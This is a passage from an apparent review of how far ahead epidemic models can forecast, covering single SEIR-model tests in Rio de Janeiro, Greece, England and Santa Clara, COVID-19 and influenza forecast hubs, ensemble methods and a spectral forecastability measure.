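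Even forecasts that adjust rapidly can underpredict cases one week ahead. When Doornik and colleagues evaluated their week-ahead forecasts of cases in US states from August 2020 to early January 2021, 27% of the outcomes were above the 80% intervals, compared with the 10% expected if the intervals were well calibrated.

### Outside shocks or missing mechanisms

Epidemics partly cause many of their own structural breaks. In a typical case, the British government imposed a lockdown as cases and deaths grew, then relaxed the rules after cases fell, and cases rose again. Falling death rates probably also led some people to take more risks, according to Castle, Doornik and Hendry. On this view, the jump in β results from a mechanism that the SEIR equations leave out, rather than from an outside shock, and forecasters who call it a break are excusing an incomplete model. *Toward World Models for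 Epidemiology* (2026) similarly treats interventions as central drivers of an epidemic.

The objection is right about the cause, and it fits Clements and Hendry's definition, in which a break is always relative to a model. If a model included how people and governments respond to the epidemic, and they responded as modelled, there would be no break. Some modellers build such feedback into their equations.

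However, this replaces one unknown with others. Suppose admissions grow by 10% a day until they reach a threshold at which the government imposes a lockdown, then shrink by 5% a day. If the threshold is known to be ten times the present level, the lockdown comes in about 23 days. An error of one percentage point in the growth rate moves that date by two or three days. Admissions still peak at the same level, so later admissions change by only about 13%, a far smaller error than ignoring the lockdown would produce. But if the forecaster knows only that the threshold is between five and twenty times the present level, the lockdown could come anywhere from day 16 to day 30. The height of the peak is then uncertain too, and a one-week error in the date changes later admissions by a factor of nearly three.

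The rule can change as well. People may comply less with a second lockdown than with the first, and a government may tolerate more admissions once vaccines are available. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* notes that assumptions about how an intervention alters transmission and behaviour are often unstated, or the data cannot determine them. Castle, Doornik and Hendry regard a joint model of health, policy and the economy as ideal in principle but too difficult to build for accurate forecasts at longer lead times.

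A forecast can become part of the feedback by influencing policy. Doornik and colleagues hope that theirs will do this and so turn out wrong. They suggest that such a forecast can still be useful as an estimate of how the epidemic would have gone without the policy. This is reasonable if the model was otherwise sound, but nobody can observe that epidemic, and anyone could defend a forecast that was simply too high in the same way.

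Other breaks come from outside the modeled population, such as a variant that arrives from abroad or a new definition of a COVID-19 death. *Spatio-Temporal COVID-19 Modeling*, a review of the field, concludes that Omicron exposed the fragility of models calibrated under earlier conditions, and it attributes such failures to the nature of epidemics and not to individual models. That explanation is reasonable for the central forecasts, since modeling feedback from local cases could not have predicted Omicron. It does not fully excuse the prediction intervals, because variants had already caused several waves by then and forecasters had good reason to allow for another.

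## Single models tested by repeated forecasting

Modellers can measure a forecast horizon by testing a model on past data. They calibrate the model to data up to some date, compare its forecast with what happened, then move the date forward and repeat. Some of these dates fall in calm periods, when most of the error comes from a slightly wrong growth rate r, and others fall just before a structural break.

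Few studies test a single model by repeated forecasting. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, cite a review of COVID-19 models in which people's behaviour responds to the epidemic. Of the studies reviewed, 68% calibrated a model to observed data, but only 25% compared forecasts with observed data.

Four studies each made repeated forecasts with one SEIR-type model during part of 2020, in Rio de Janeiro, Greece, England and Santa Clara County, California. Their horizons range from about a week to more than a month, partly because the studies forecast different quantities and judged the forecasts differently.

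### Ten weekly forecasts in Rio de Janeiro

Cunha, Barton and Ritto (2022), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanistic epidemic models via cross-entropy approximate Bayesian computation*, used a model with seven groups: the four SEIR groups plus asymptomatic, hospitalised and dead people. Its transmission rate β could change once, smoothly, from one level to another. They calibrated twelve parameters to the city's daily counts of COVID-19 hospital patients and total deaths so far, giving the hospital counts three times the weight. They left out data from April 2020 because the city's surveillance system was still adapting to the pandemic.

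In one test, Cunha and colleagues calibrated the model to May and compared its forecast with June. The forecast was reasonably accurate for the first seven days, but after that the median forecast was about 25% too low for hospital patients and up to about 10% too high for total deaths. They consider this very good given how short a time ahead epidemics can be forecast, and argue that a forecast a month ahead helps a city avoid running out of beds even if it only gets the order of magnitude right.

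The 10% figure understates the error in forecasting new deaths because it is based on cumulative deaths. If the total rises from 1,000 to 1,500 during June, a forecast total of 1,650 is only 10% too high, but it implies 650 deaths that month instead of 500, an error of 30%.

The longer test has ten forecasts, each 30 days ahead. Every calibration window starts on 1 May. The first ends on 7 May, and each later window is a week longer than the one before, up to 70 days.

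| Last day of data | Window | Fit to past data | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 14 and 21 May | 7–21 days | Modest | Far from the later trend |
| 28 May, 4, 11 and 18 June | 28–49 days | Much better | Reasonably accurate for a week, then gradually worse, but roughly following the trend for 30 days |
| 25 June, 2 and 9 July | 56–70 days | Excellent | Good for a week, then a marked divergence |

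Cunha and colleagues blame the early failures on the data. The hospital figures for the start of May lack the usual daily fluctuations, probably because of under-reporting. The first calibration also had to estimate 12 parameters from only 14 numbers, seven days of each of two series.

The last three forecasts had the most data and the best fits, but they failed after a week because a second wave began in July. The model allowed only one change in β, which had already occurred, so it could not reproduce a new rise in transmission. Cunha and colleagues suggest adding another infection plateau, but they did not test this.

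They also conclude that more data generally give a longer horizon, but their results support this only up to the middle of June. As the window grew over the ten weeks, the records also improved and the epidemic changed phase, so the test cannot separate the three effects. Running a rolling window alongside the expanding one would have helped to separate them.

Cunha and colleagues judged the ten forecasts by eye, without reporting errors for each lead time or comparing the model with a simple baseline. A persistence forecast might have done as well in weeks when the number of patients was changing slowly. The 95% bands contained most observations, including in the first three forecasts, but their width partly reflects a loose rule for accepting simulations. The rule kept every simulated epidemic whose weighted squared relative error was below 0.1. The square root of 0.1 is 0.32, so accepted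 curves could typically miss the data by up to about 32%. In the May calibration, 87% of 2,000 simulations passed.

They report that quantitative forecasts are good for up to two weeks and that the general trend holds for up to a month. But their description of the individual forecasts supports about one week of good accuracy, and all ten were worse in the second week.

### A fixed error limit in Greece

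A numerical limit on error makes the forecast horizon less subjective. *On the Transmission Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in a Temperate Climate* (Kioutsioukis and Stilianakis, 2021) defines the horizon as the time until the root mean square error exceeds 10% of the mean observed value. Its model separates infectious people with symptoms from those without and gives each group its own transmission rate. From 15 February to 15 December 2020, the study fixes every parameter except the transmission rate of people with symptoms.

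They calibrated that rate to deaths instead of cases because case counts from different months were not comparable. Greece carried out about 7,000 tests a week in March and April but 130,000 a week in September and October, and it gradually added rapid tests and random sampling. Each calibration used a rolling 25-day window. They then ran the model for another 30 days and recorded when the error passed the limit.

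The forecast horizon was shortest, at roughly one week, in March and November, when the epidemic curve was changing fastest. It exceeded four weeks between April and July. Kioutsioukis and Stilianakis found that high and variable transmission rates were associated with short horizons, and that forecasts were least reliable while the epidemic was growing. They concluded that the current state of the epidemic indicates how far ahead a forecast will be reliable.

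This is the clearest evidence among the four studies that one model can have very different horizons within a single year. The long horizons overstate the model's skill, though, because its death series is a running total, which hardly changes when few people are dying. Suppose a country has had 180 deaths and then records one a day. A forecast of no further deaths would be wrong every day, but its root mean square error over the next 30 days would be about 18, or 9% of the mean total, which is within the 10% limit.

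This probably explains why the horizon did not shrink sharply in the summer, even though the estimated transmission rate jumped to 0.58 per day at the beginning of July, its second-highest peak of the year. The rate probably jumped because Greece had relaxed its rules and opened the tourist season a few weeks before. The horizon fell to its minimum of about a week only in March and November.

The March forecasts also appear to use information from later months, because Kioutsioukis and Stilianakis decided which parameters to fix after calibrating the model to data up to 31 May. They report that the fixed parameters hardly changed between the phases of the epidemic, which makes this less of a problem. The forecasts also have no baseline or prediction intervals, so the study cannot show whether the model beat a simpler rule or how uncertain its forecasts were.

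### Interval coverage in England

Hospital managers need a range to plan for, and the English study tested the ranges forecast by EpiBeds, the hospital model by Overton and colleagues in which β steps to a new value on chosen dates. They calibrated it to daily hospital admissions, occupied beds, intensive-care beds and deaths in hospital. From 1 April to December 2020, they forecast all four series 14 days ahead on the 1st and 15th of each month, assuming that transmission would not change. This gave about 18 forecasts and 1,000 observations to compare them with.

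The 90% prediction intervals contained 77% of the observations (80% for both beds and deaths, 76% for admissions and 73% for intensive-care beds). Observations fell outside the intervals more than twice as often as they should have. Overton and colleagues regard this as reasonably good, and say that many of the misses came when an intervention started during the forecast period.

Individual forecasts failed for different reasons. On 1 April, a week after the lockdown began, the intervals were so wide that they included both a growing and a shrinking epidemic. Such a forecast counts as a success when scored by coverage, but it would not have helped a hospital decide whether to add beds. By 15 April admissions had peaked, but the model could not fit all four of its data series at once, underestimated the fall in transmission and forecast too many patients. Overton and colleagues suspect that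 the causes were poor early data, uncertain lengths of stay and a change in who was being admitted.

The forecasts were then reliable into the summer, and they anticipated the autumn rise. In September and October, infections moved from younger to older people, who are less likely to enter intensive care and more likely to die. The model got the general growth right, but its forecasts were too high for intensive care and too low for deaths. This was a structural break in severity rather than transmission, and EpiBeds could not represent it because it has no age groups.

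The forecast of 1 December missed the trend completely. An earlier rise in transmission matters more here than the end of England's second lockdown the next day. When Overton and colleagues later fitted the whole wave, they estimated that R(t) had risen from 0.80 to 1.15 around 18 November. Because admissions lag infections by ten days, the admissions data on 1 December reflected only about three days of the new growth.

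If each infection takes five days to cause the next, infections fall by roughly 4.5% a day when R(t) is 0.80 and grow by roughly 2.8% a day when it is 1.15. A forecast that continued the 4.5% daily decline after R(t) rose to 1.15 would be too low by a factor of about 2.8 after two weeks, even if the end of the lockdown had no effect.

That single forecast can explain less than half of the shortfall in coverage. Coverage was 13 percentage points below 90%, and the forecast would have contributed only 5.6 points (56 misses out of about 1,000) even if every observation in all four series had fallen outside its interval.

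Overton and colleagues pooled all lead times from 1 to 14 days in the coverage figures. Most of the next day's patients are already in hospital, so one-day intervals for occupied beds should be easy to get right, and coverage at 14 days may be well below 77%. Overton and colleagues also did not compare EpiBeds with a baseline.

### Deaths and cases in Santa Clara County

A team at Stanford University began building a COVID-19 model for Santa Clara County on 13 March 2020, four days after the county's first reported death. The model was for a public website where people could explore the effects of restrictions. In *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Childs, Kain and colleagues (2021) later tested the early version, without correcting its flaws, to find out how long a hastily built model stays useful.

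Childs and colleagues used a stochastic SEIR model with separate groups for different degrees of illness. β has one value before any restrictions, a lower one once people began working from home and another from 17 March, when the county ordered residents to stay at home. They refitted the model to daily reported deaths every week from 1 April to 24 June, which gives 13 forecast origins. They estimated only the initial β, the effect of the order and the number of people exposed at the start. For the rest, they used published values or tried 200 plausible combinations.

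The estimates of R(t) under the order were unstable in April, with medians from 0.18 to 1.02. On 15 April the model estimated with high confidence that R(t) was below 1. A week later, after a rise in deaths, mostly in care homes, the estimates ranged from 0.76 to 1.34. By 27 May the median had settled at 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.71.

Childs and colleagues conclude that fits made between 22 April and 27 May accurately predicted the epidemic through June. This overstates the accuracy of the 22 April forecast, which was so uncertain that it included both growth and decline. The later fits followed deaths well, but all the projections missed the rise in cases that began in late May, and most showed cases falling. From 3 June, the model could not reproduce even the increase in cases that had already happened.

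They scored the death forecasts over 14 days with the quadratic score. For one day it is

score = −2p(y) + Σ p(k)²

where p(k) is the forecast probability of k deaths, y is the number that occurred and the sum runs over every possible count. A lower score is better. The forecasts scored best from mid-May to early June, although from mid-May the model tended to predict too few deaths.

The scoring partly explains this apparent contradiction, because scores improve when there are few deaths to forecast. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 5 scores −0.22 if exactly five people die, while a forecast with a mean of 0.1 gets a better score, −0.98, if nobody dies. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the fall in deaths rather than from a better model. Comparing the model with a baseline would have shown how much, since the baseline's score would also have improved as deaths fell.

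Forecasting deaths also postponed the failure. In the model, death comes an average of 23.5 days after first symptoms, so most deaths in a 14-day forecast are of people already ill on the day of the forecast. The county began to relax its order on 4 May. If symptoms take about five days to appear, the first effects on deaths should have come around the start of June, when the forecasts began to deteriorate.

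The link between cases and deaths then also changed. Reported cases passed 300 a day in the third week of July, but deaths stayed fairly flat through July and August. Childs and colleagues suggest that infections had shifted towards people at lower risk, that care homes had become safer and that wider testing was finding milder cases. Their model assumed a constant death rate, so they could not have used it to infer the summer wave from deaths.

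They recommend that modellers routinely score short forecasts during an epidemic, to get an early warning when a model stops working. Here the score would have given a poor warning, because it was at its best just before the model failed. Comparing the model with case data, which they had not used for calibration, gave a clearer warning. It therefore seems useful to check a model against a second data series, even one too biased for calibration.

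Childs and colleagues warn that their forecast bands are too narrow because they ignored the uncertainty in the published values and in the three fitted quantities.

### Why the horizons differ

| Place | Forecast | Test | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | Hospital patients and total deaths, 30 days | By eye | Accurate for a week, trend for a month | Diverged after a week as a second wave began |
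| Greece | Deaths, 30 days | Error under 10% | Over four weeks, April–July | About one week, March and November |
| England | Admissions, beds, intensive care and deaths, 14 days | Coverage of 90% intervals | Reliable for 14 days from May into the summer | Missed the trend, 1 December |
| Santa Clara | Deaths, 14 days, and cases | Quadratic score for deaths, by eye for cases | Deaths through June | Missed the rise in cases from late May |

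In all four places, the good forecasts beyond a week came when transmission was steady or when its changes had not yet affected the data. Poor forecasts came near a change in transmission, or in the first weeks, when data were scarce and unreliable. The studies do not support a single number of weeks that SEIR models can forecast ahead, even for one model in one country.

Much of the difference between the reported horizons comes from which quantity was forecast. When the growth rate r jumps by 0.08 per day on the day of the forecast, as in the earlier example, infections two weeks later are about 3.1 times the forecast and admissions 1.4 times. Deaths outside intensive care still match the forecast, because they occur about 19 days after infection with the average delays in EpiBeds. Three teams that each forecast one of these quantities and missed the same jump in r would therefore report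 different horizons, and the team forecasting deaths would report the longest.

The criterion used to judge a forecast matters as much. Under the Greek limit of 10%, the Rio forecast made at the end of May would have a horizon of little more than a week for hospital patients and about a month for total deaths. It would probably meet the English criterion for both, because its bands were wide enough to contain most of the data.

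The measured horizon also depends on which phases of the epidemic a test covers. The Greek study covered ten months and two waves, so it recorded both short and long horizons. If it had covered only April to July, it would have reported a horizon of more than four weeks. The Santa Clara study ended in June, before the summer wave was well under way, and the Rio study ended as its second wave began.

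Kioutsioukis and Stilianakis may be right that a fast-changing curve is a sign of a short horizon, and a forecaster can see such a curve when making the forecast. It is much less safe to infer a long horizon from a curve that is not changing fast. In Santa Clara, deaths were falling and the estimate of R(t) was at its most precise in late May, just as cases began to rise. In England, admissions were falling when the model missed the December wave.

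None of the four studies compared its model with a simple baseline, so none measured forecast skill. They show how long the forecasts stayed close to the data, but not whether a persistence forecast would have stayed just as close. All four also cover COVID-19 in 2020, when governments changed the rules unusually often and few people were immune. Forecast horizons may be longer for an endemic disease with regular seasons.

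### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers generally accept that forecast accuracy degrades rapidly beyond a month, according to *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. Some recent studies claim to forecast much further ahead. In *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology*, Bowie and Friston (2025) report that their UK projections three, six and twelve months ahead came within 10% of the outcome. They used dynamic causal modelling, a Bayesian method that Friston first developed for brain imaging.

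Accurate projections came only from the period before highly transmissible variants emerged and from the end of the pandemic. Bowie and Friston identified those phases afterwards. A planner in the middle of the pandemic, when projections were most needed, could not have known whether a given projection belonged to one of them.

Shams Eddin and colleagues tested four compartmental models on US data, running each for 120 days from five start dates. The simplest was an SIR model, and the others added deaths, asymptomatic infections or several levels of severity. Each model missed the date of the peak by more than 60 days in at least one of the five periods. The added compartments did not reliably improve the forecasts. The SIR model was 81 days off for the period starting in April 2021 but only 7 days off for the winter of 2020–21, when one of the more elaborate models was 46 days off.

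They also compared two ways of calibrating the model for the Omicron wave. When they calibrated it once, with data from before the wave, it underestimated infections in January 2022 by an average of 9.7 million. When they recalibrated it every five days, its estimates followed the wave closely and peaked at nearly the right time and height.

In the second result, the model was recalibrated every five days, so the smooth curve on the chart is a series of forecasts made at most five days ahead. It does not show that recalibration makes a 120-day forecast accurate. A persistence forecast updated every five days would also have followed the wave, a few days late. Shams Eddin and colleagues accept that the recalibrated model suits short-term decisions, and recommend models calibrated once for long-term planning. That advice is doubtful because, by their own figures, the SIR model they favour for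 such planning overestimated infections in July 2021 by an average of 14.8 million.

Tests that include a baseline or a rival model are more informative. Rama and colleagues made repeated forecasts of two artificial epidemics with a constant β, from 27 dates for an R₀ of 1.5 and from 17 dates for an R₀ of 2. Their scores relative to the baseline generally improved as the lead time increased from one week to four. They point out that this does not necessarily mean the forecasts became more accurate. The baseline's errors grew faster than the model's, and a score relative to a baseline can therefore improve with lead time even as the model's own errors grow. The largest errors came around the peak, even though β never changed.

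The choice of comparison model can also make a model's forecasts look better than they are. Hong and colleagues made monthly rolling forecasts for Texas, California, Colorado and Arizona from hospital data for the first year of the pandemic. Their model, in which people's compliance with distancing responds to the number of infections, forecast more accurately over short and medium ranges than an SEIR model whose β varied only with the season. This comparison is a fair test of whether behaviour matters but a weak test of forecast skill, because an SEIR model without any behavioural response cannot represent the distancing of 2020. A persistence forecast may be harder to beat.

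*Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* describes a test, with weekly updates from 8 June 2020, of a model that used data on where people went. The modellers fixed movement, indoor contacts and reporting rates at the values known on each forecast date, so the forecasts did not use later movement data. Forecasts one week ahead generally agreed with the case counts in each neighbourhood, which is consistent with the results from Rio, Greece and England.

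Even very short forecasts can go wrong if the model does not start from the latest data. *A Novel Framework for Modeling Quarantinable Disease Transmission* (2025) reports a test that used a rolling 30-day window, starting in September 2020, to forecast the next day's recoveries, confirmed cases and deaths. A plain SEIR model did worse than the alternatives throughout, although an LSTM, a type of neural network, was only slightly better.

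An error in the growth rate r has almost no time to compound over one day, so it is probably not the main cause of error in a one-day forecast. An SEIR curve fitted to 30 days of data with constant parameters may not pass through the last point. If cases are growing by 2% a day, a forecast of no change will be about 2% too low the next day, while an SEIR curve that runs 5% below the latest count will be about 5% too low, even if its growth rate is exactly right.

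## What comparisons of many forecasting models show

Modellers usually test their own models after they know the outcome, and often without a baseline. In a forecast hub, many teams forecast the same quantities in the same format, by a shared weekly deadline before the outcome is known. The organisers later score every team against the same data and baseline.

In the German and Polish COVID-19 hub, teams could use data up to Monday and had to submit by 3 p.m. on Tuesday. Each forecast had a central value and 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. The quantiles provide the median and eleven intervals used to calculate the weighted interval score. The organisers registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so they could not pick a flattering measure afterwards. Bracher and colleagues warn that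 retrospective tests tend to be too optimistic, because some benefit of hindsight remains even if modellers imitate the delays and gaps of real-time data.

### US case forecasts, 2020–2021

The largest evaluation is *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, by Velma Lopez and colleagues. It covers forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead, submitted between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021. Sixty-seven teams submitted about 15 million forecasts, and Lopez and colleagues kept the 9.7 million from 24 teams that had covered enough places and weeks. About 97% of these are for single counties, and the national results are based on about 5,000.

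For the states, only 7 of 22 teams scored better than the baseline, which was a persistence forecast. For the country, 11 did. These counts do not support the statement in Lopez and colleagues' abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline.

Accuracy and coverage were worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead, but even short-range forecasts did poorly when a wave began. In November 2020, the 95% intervals of the hub's combined forecast contained fewer than half of the state counts even one week ahead. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, and the last combined forecast it posted did worse still. As Omicron spread, reported cases fell outside that forecast's 95% intervals in most places at every lead time.

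Lopez and colleagues also estimated R(t) for each state and week, and used it to label the epidemic as increasing, at a peak, decreasing or at a low point. Most models did worst in the increasing phase and next worst in the decreasing phase. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the observed values fell within the 95% intervals. Teams generally forecast too few cases during growth and too many during decline. Bhatia and colleagues found the opposite for Ebola, with too many cases forecast during growth and too few during decline, so the same correction would not work for both epidemics.

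The models tended to follow changes in the epidemic's direction instead of anticipating them. Forecasts that gave at least a 75% chance of higher counts were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks. Only 3 of the 26 models assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. The models' relatively good scores at peaks overstate their skill, because those scores were compared with the baseline's average over all phases, and a persistence forecast also does well at a peak.

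A flat forecast can score better than a model that correctly forecasts growth if the model's interval is too narrow. Suppose cases rise from 100 to 150. The model forecasts 120, with a 95% interval of 110 to 130, while the flat baseline forecasts 100, with a 95% interval of 45 to 155. The model's central forecast is closer, but its weighted interval score, calculated with that single interval, is 23.7, against 18.5 for the baseline (lower is better). This happened often in the US hub, where the baseline scored better than most teams in the increasing and decreasing phases only because its intervals were wider. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the outcomes, and the worst team's 95% intervals contained 23%.

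The results hardly changed when Lopez and colleagues left out weeks with revised counts or with obvious outliers, so late corrections to the data do not explain the failures.

### Germany and Poland

The German and Polish hub scored forecasts up to four weeks ahead but focused on the first two weeks, because its organisers expected unforeseen policy changes to matter less over that period. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* applies the same reasoning to new variants. For longer periods, the organisers considered scenarios more meaningful than forecasts, especially for cases.

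The evaluation had two parts, covering October to December 2020 and January to April 2021. The table gives the skill of the hub's combined forecast for Germany relative to persistence, calculated from the published average scores.

| Quantity | Period | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | October–December 2020 | +38% | +2% |
| Cases | January–April 2021 | +41% | +27% |
| Deaths | October–December 2020 | +49% | +58% |
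| Deaths | January–April 2021 | +46% | +57% |

Skill at forecasting cases shrank with lead time, while skill at forecasting deaths grew. Each figure comes from only 9 to 12 weekly forecasts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Skill for cases two weeks ahead was low in autumn 2020 partly because German cases levelled off in November, which suited the baseline, a forecast of no change. In early 2021 cases fell for weeks and then rose for weeks, which made this baseline easy to beat. The hub therefore included a second simple rule, which continues the latest weekly growth rate if the last three weekly counts rise or fall steadily and otherwise forecasts no change. Two weeks ahead in early 2021, the combined forecast was only 13% better than this rule for German cases, but 54% better for deaths.

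Over the two periods together, the combined forecast of cases three or four weeks ahead was no better than assuming that cases would stay at their latest level, which supports the organisers' decision to concentrate on short lead times. That decision looks too cautious for deaths, because the forecast intervals contained the observed number of deaths about as often as stated, even four weeks ahead.

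Simple rules also did best in a rolling test on global daily COVID-19 cases from January to July 2020. A "drift" forecast, which continues the average past change in a straight line, had the smallest errors 1, 7 and 14 days ahead, beating ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Prophet, a widely used forecasting package. Three days ahead, the best forecast repeated the figures from the same weekdays a week earlier. Such rules probably work well on global counts because these add up many local epidemics whose turning points partly cancel out.

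### Why deaths are easier to forecast than cases

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) found that two-thirds of 27 models beat a naive baseline for US deaths. For state case counts, the share was about a third. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* evaluates forecasts that the European hub collected for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The hub's combined forecast got worse with lead time for cases but stayed about equally good for deaths up to four weeks ahead. The paper advises relying more on death forecasts than on case forecasts more than two weeks ahead.

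Recent case counts are a leading indicator of deaths because they rise and fall earlier and are already available on the forecast date. A forecaster can estimate what share of cases lead to death, and after how long, without predicting how transmission will change. Cases have no routinely collected leading indicator, so forecasting them requires projecting transmission itself. Lopez and colleagues point out that the successful US death forecasts and French hospital forecasts generally used local case reports as an input.

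Forecasters have looked for a leading indicator of cases. According to Lopez and colleagues, internet searches, medical claims and online surveys improved case forecasts only modestly, and wastewater gave mixed results.

Death forecasts are accurate partly because they describe infections that have already happened, which makes them less useful for deciding whether to act against the next ones. They also depend on a stable link between cases and deaths, which did not hold in Santa Clara County in summer 2020. Even so, the German hub's combined forecast often got the direction of deaths right at turning points and missed mainly on the timing. On 4 January 2021 it predicted a fall in deaths that began two weeks later, and in late March it predicted an upturn that also came later than forecast.

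### Compartmental models against other methods

The US evaluation could not establish which type of model works best, because many teams described their methods only briefly and changed them along the way. LNQ-ens1, the model with the best overall results, combined three machine-learning models using weights that its team set by hand each week. But the team submitted forecasts for only about two-thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, so its results exclude the Delta and Omicron waves, which the remaining teams forecast so badly.

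The organisers sorted the models by type, so the German results for early 2021 allow a rough comparison between types. Of the six compartmental models that forecast German cases, three beat persistence one week ahead and three, not all the same ones, beat it two weeks ahead. Among three models that projected growth rates or used the renewal approach, which calculates new infections from earlier ones, one beat persistence at each lead time. Only one compartmental model, an SEIR-type model called itwm-dSEIR, also beat the rule that continues the latest growth rate. So did a panel of people who drew their forecasts by judgement.

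In Poland, a stochastic SEIR model had the best score for cases one week ahead. Two weeks ahead, its central forecast for cases was still closer than the combined forecast, but its 95% intervals were far too narrow and contained only a third of the outcomes. For deaths two weeks ahead, they contained none of the twelve outcomes. Its central death forecasts missed by an average of 288 a week, against 416 for persistence, but because its intervals were so narrow, its weighted interval score was almost the same as that of persistence (267 against 275).

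The best Polish case forecasts at longer range came from two agent-based models, which simulate individual people instead of groups. Both forecast the peak of early April 2021, while most other models forecast a continued rise. Two weeks ahead, one of them scored on average 30% better than the combined forecast. The two teams later explained that they had expected the restrictions of 27 March and possibly a seasonal decline. Their advantage may therefore have come more from knowing the country than from simulating individuals. A compartmental modeller who lowered β on the same date could have forecast the downturn too.

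### What combining forecasts repairs

An ensemble combines several models' forecasts into one. The hubs mostly take the median of the submitted values for each quantile, so the ensemble's 90th percentile is the median of the teams' 90th percentiles. In Europe, the ensemble scored better than 83% of the individual models' forecasts for cases and 91% for deaths. In the US, it was one of only two forecasts that did at least as well as persistence in every state.

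Combining forecasts helps because the models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose 20 models estimate the growth rate r with independent errors of 0.02 per day. Averaging them cuts the error to about 0.0045. But if a new variant then raises r by 0.08, all 20 estimates will be too low by about that much, and so will their average. Averaging can't remove an error that nearly all the models share, such as one caused by an unforeseen change in transmission.

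Taking medians of quantiles can also hide disagreement between models. Suppose one model forecasts 100 admissions, with a 95% interval of 80 to 120, and another forecasts 200, with an interval of 160 to 240. Combining their quantiles gives 150, with an interval of 120 to 180, which excludes both central forecasts. Treating the two models as equally likely to be right would instead give a 95% interval of about 83 to 234. The effect is usually milder with many models, but an ensemble of overconfident models tends to be overconfident too.

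An ensemble can miss the rise of a new variant, as happened with Alpha in Germany. In February 2021, total cases were falling while Alpha cases were growing. Most models, and the ensemble, forecast a continued decline until the upturn was visible in the data at the end of the month. One model, which extrapolated recent growth in each county and added up the results, forecast a rise as early as 15 February, when a few German states had already seen slight increases.

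A single outlying forecast hardly moves a median, whether it is wrong or the only correct one. The hub had good reason not to trust this one. Earlier in the decline, the same model had forecast upturns that did not happen, and its average score over the whole study was worse than that of a persistence forecast.

Organisers can also give more weight to models that have done well recently. This brought no clear benefit in Germany and Poland, because the best models kept changing. The US hub's weighted ensemble did not forecast cases better than its unweighted median either.

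### Influenza seasons from 2022 to 2025

Influenza forecasting is a test of how well hubs do when waves return every year. The CDC has run influenza forecasting since 2013. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) evaluated forecasts of weekly hospital admissions for the current week and the next three weeks. The table shows the plain median ensemble's national results.

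| Season | Ensemble's score | Baseline's score | Skill | Ensemble's 95% coverage | Baseline's 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,590 | 3,716 | +30% | 81% | 64% |
| 2023–24 | 1,804 | 2,454 | +26% | 91% | 85% |
| 2024–25 | 2,828 | 5,025 | +44% | 92% | 71% |

The ensemble beat the persistence forecast in every season, and the results for single states were similar. Its coverage was far better than coverage for COVID-19 cases in growth phases, although the ensemble's figures are averages over whole seasons. Part of the advantage may come from the seasons being regular and from forecasting admissions instead of cases.

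The ensemble's skill relative to a flat forecast was highest in 2024–25, even though its own score was the worst of the three seasons. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, that season had two peaks and more than 50,000 admissions in its worst week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in the worst week of each of the two previous seasons. A flat forecast does badly when admissions change that fast, so the ensemble's lead over it widened.

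Frutos and colleagues also tested ensembles that weighted each model by its score over the previous two, four or six weeks, capping any model's weight at 30%. In each season some of these beat the plain median, but not the same ones each time. A median with six weeks of training was 9% better than the plain median for national admissions in 2023–24 and 8% worse in 2024–25. The best national method in 2024–25, a mean with two weeks of training, was 20% better than the plain median, but in 2022–23 its score was more than twice the plain median's. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short training windows suit seasons with rapid changes and long ones suit stable seasons. As with calibration windows, the forecaster does not know in advance which kind of season is coming. They consider the plain median the safer choice until one method is consistently better.

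Machine-learned models have done well in some of these seasons. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* presents Influpaint, which fills in the remaining weeks of a season using a type of neural network best known for generating images. In 2022–23 it ranked ninth of 17 models on absolute error, and its 50% intervals contained only 36% of the outcomes. After changes to the algorithm and the training data, it was among the top models in 2024–25. Another data-driven model, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, beat both persistence and one of the historically strongest entries in the first five weeks of 2024–25. A single good season or five good weeks is limited evidence because rankings change so much from year to year. None of these evaluations covers the 2025–26 season.

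In *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time*, Wolffram (2025) describes an ensemble that combines nowcasting with forecasting for a German hub on respiratory infections. In an earlier German hub, nowcasts reduced the bias from late reports, especially when organisers combined nowcasts from several teams.

### Measuring how forecastable a series is

If every model does badly in a given season, the season itself may be hard to forecast. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, measured this without any epidemic model. Their measure starts from the spectral density f(ω), which describes how much of a series' variation occurs at each frequency ω, scaled so that it adds up to 1. Forecastability is then

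Ω = 1 − H / ln(2π), with H = −∫ f(ω) ln f(ω) dω

where the integral runs from −π to π. Pure noise spreads its variation evenly over all frequencies and scores 0. A perfect sine wave concentrates it at one frequency and scores 1. Scarpino and Petri's permutation entropy depends on the order of successive values, whereas this measure depends on how regular the cycles are.

For influenza admissions in California, forecastability ranged from 19.5% in the 2021–22 season to 41.6% in 2017–18. Admissions were generally more forecastable in larger populations, probably because random fluctuations partly cancel out in large counts. For COVID-19 admissions in 2022–23, forecastability was 10% in Idaho and 30% for the whole US, and the ensemble's relative error, measured by the weighted interval score, was 26% in Idaho and 14% for the whole US.

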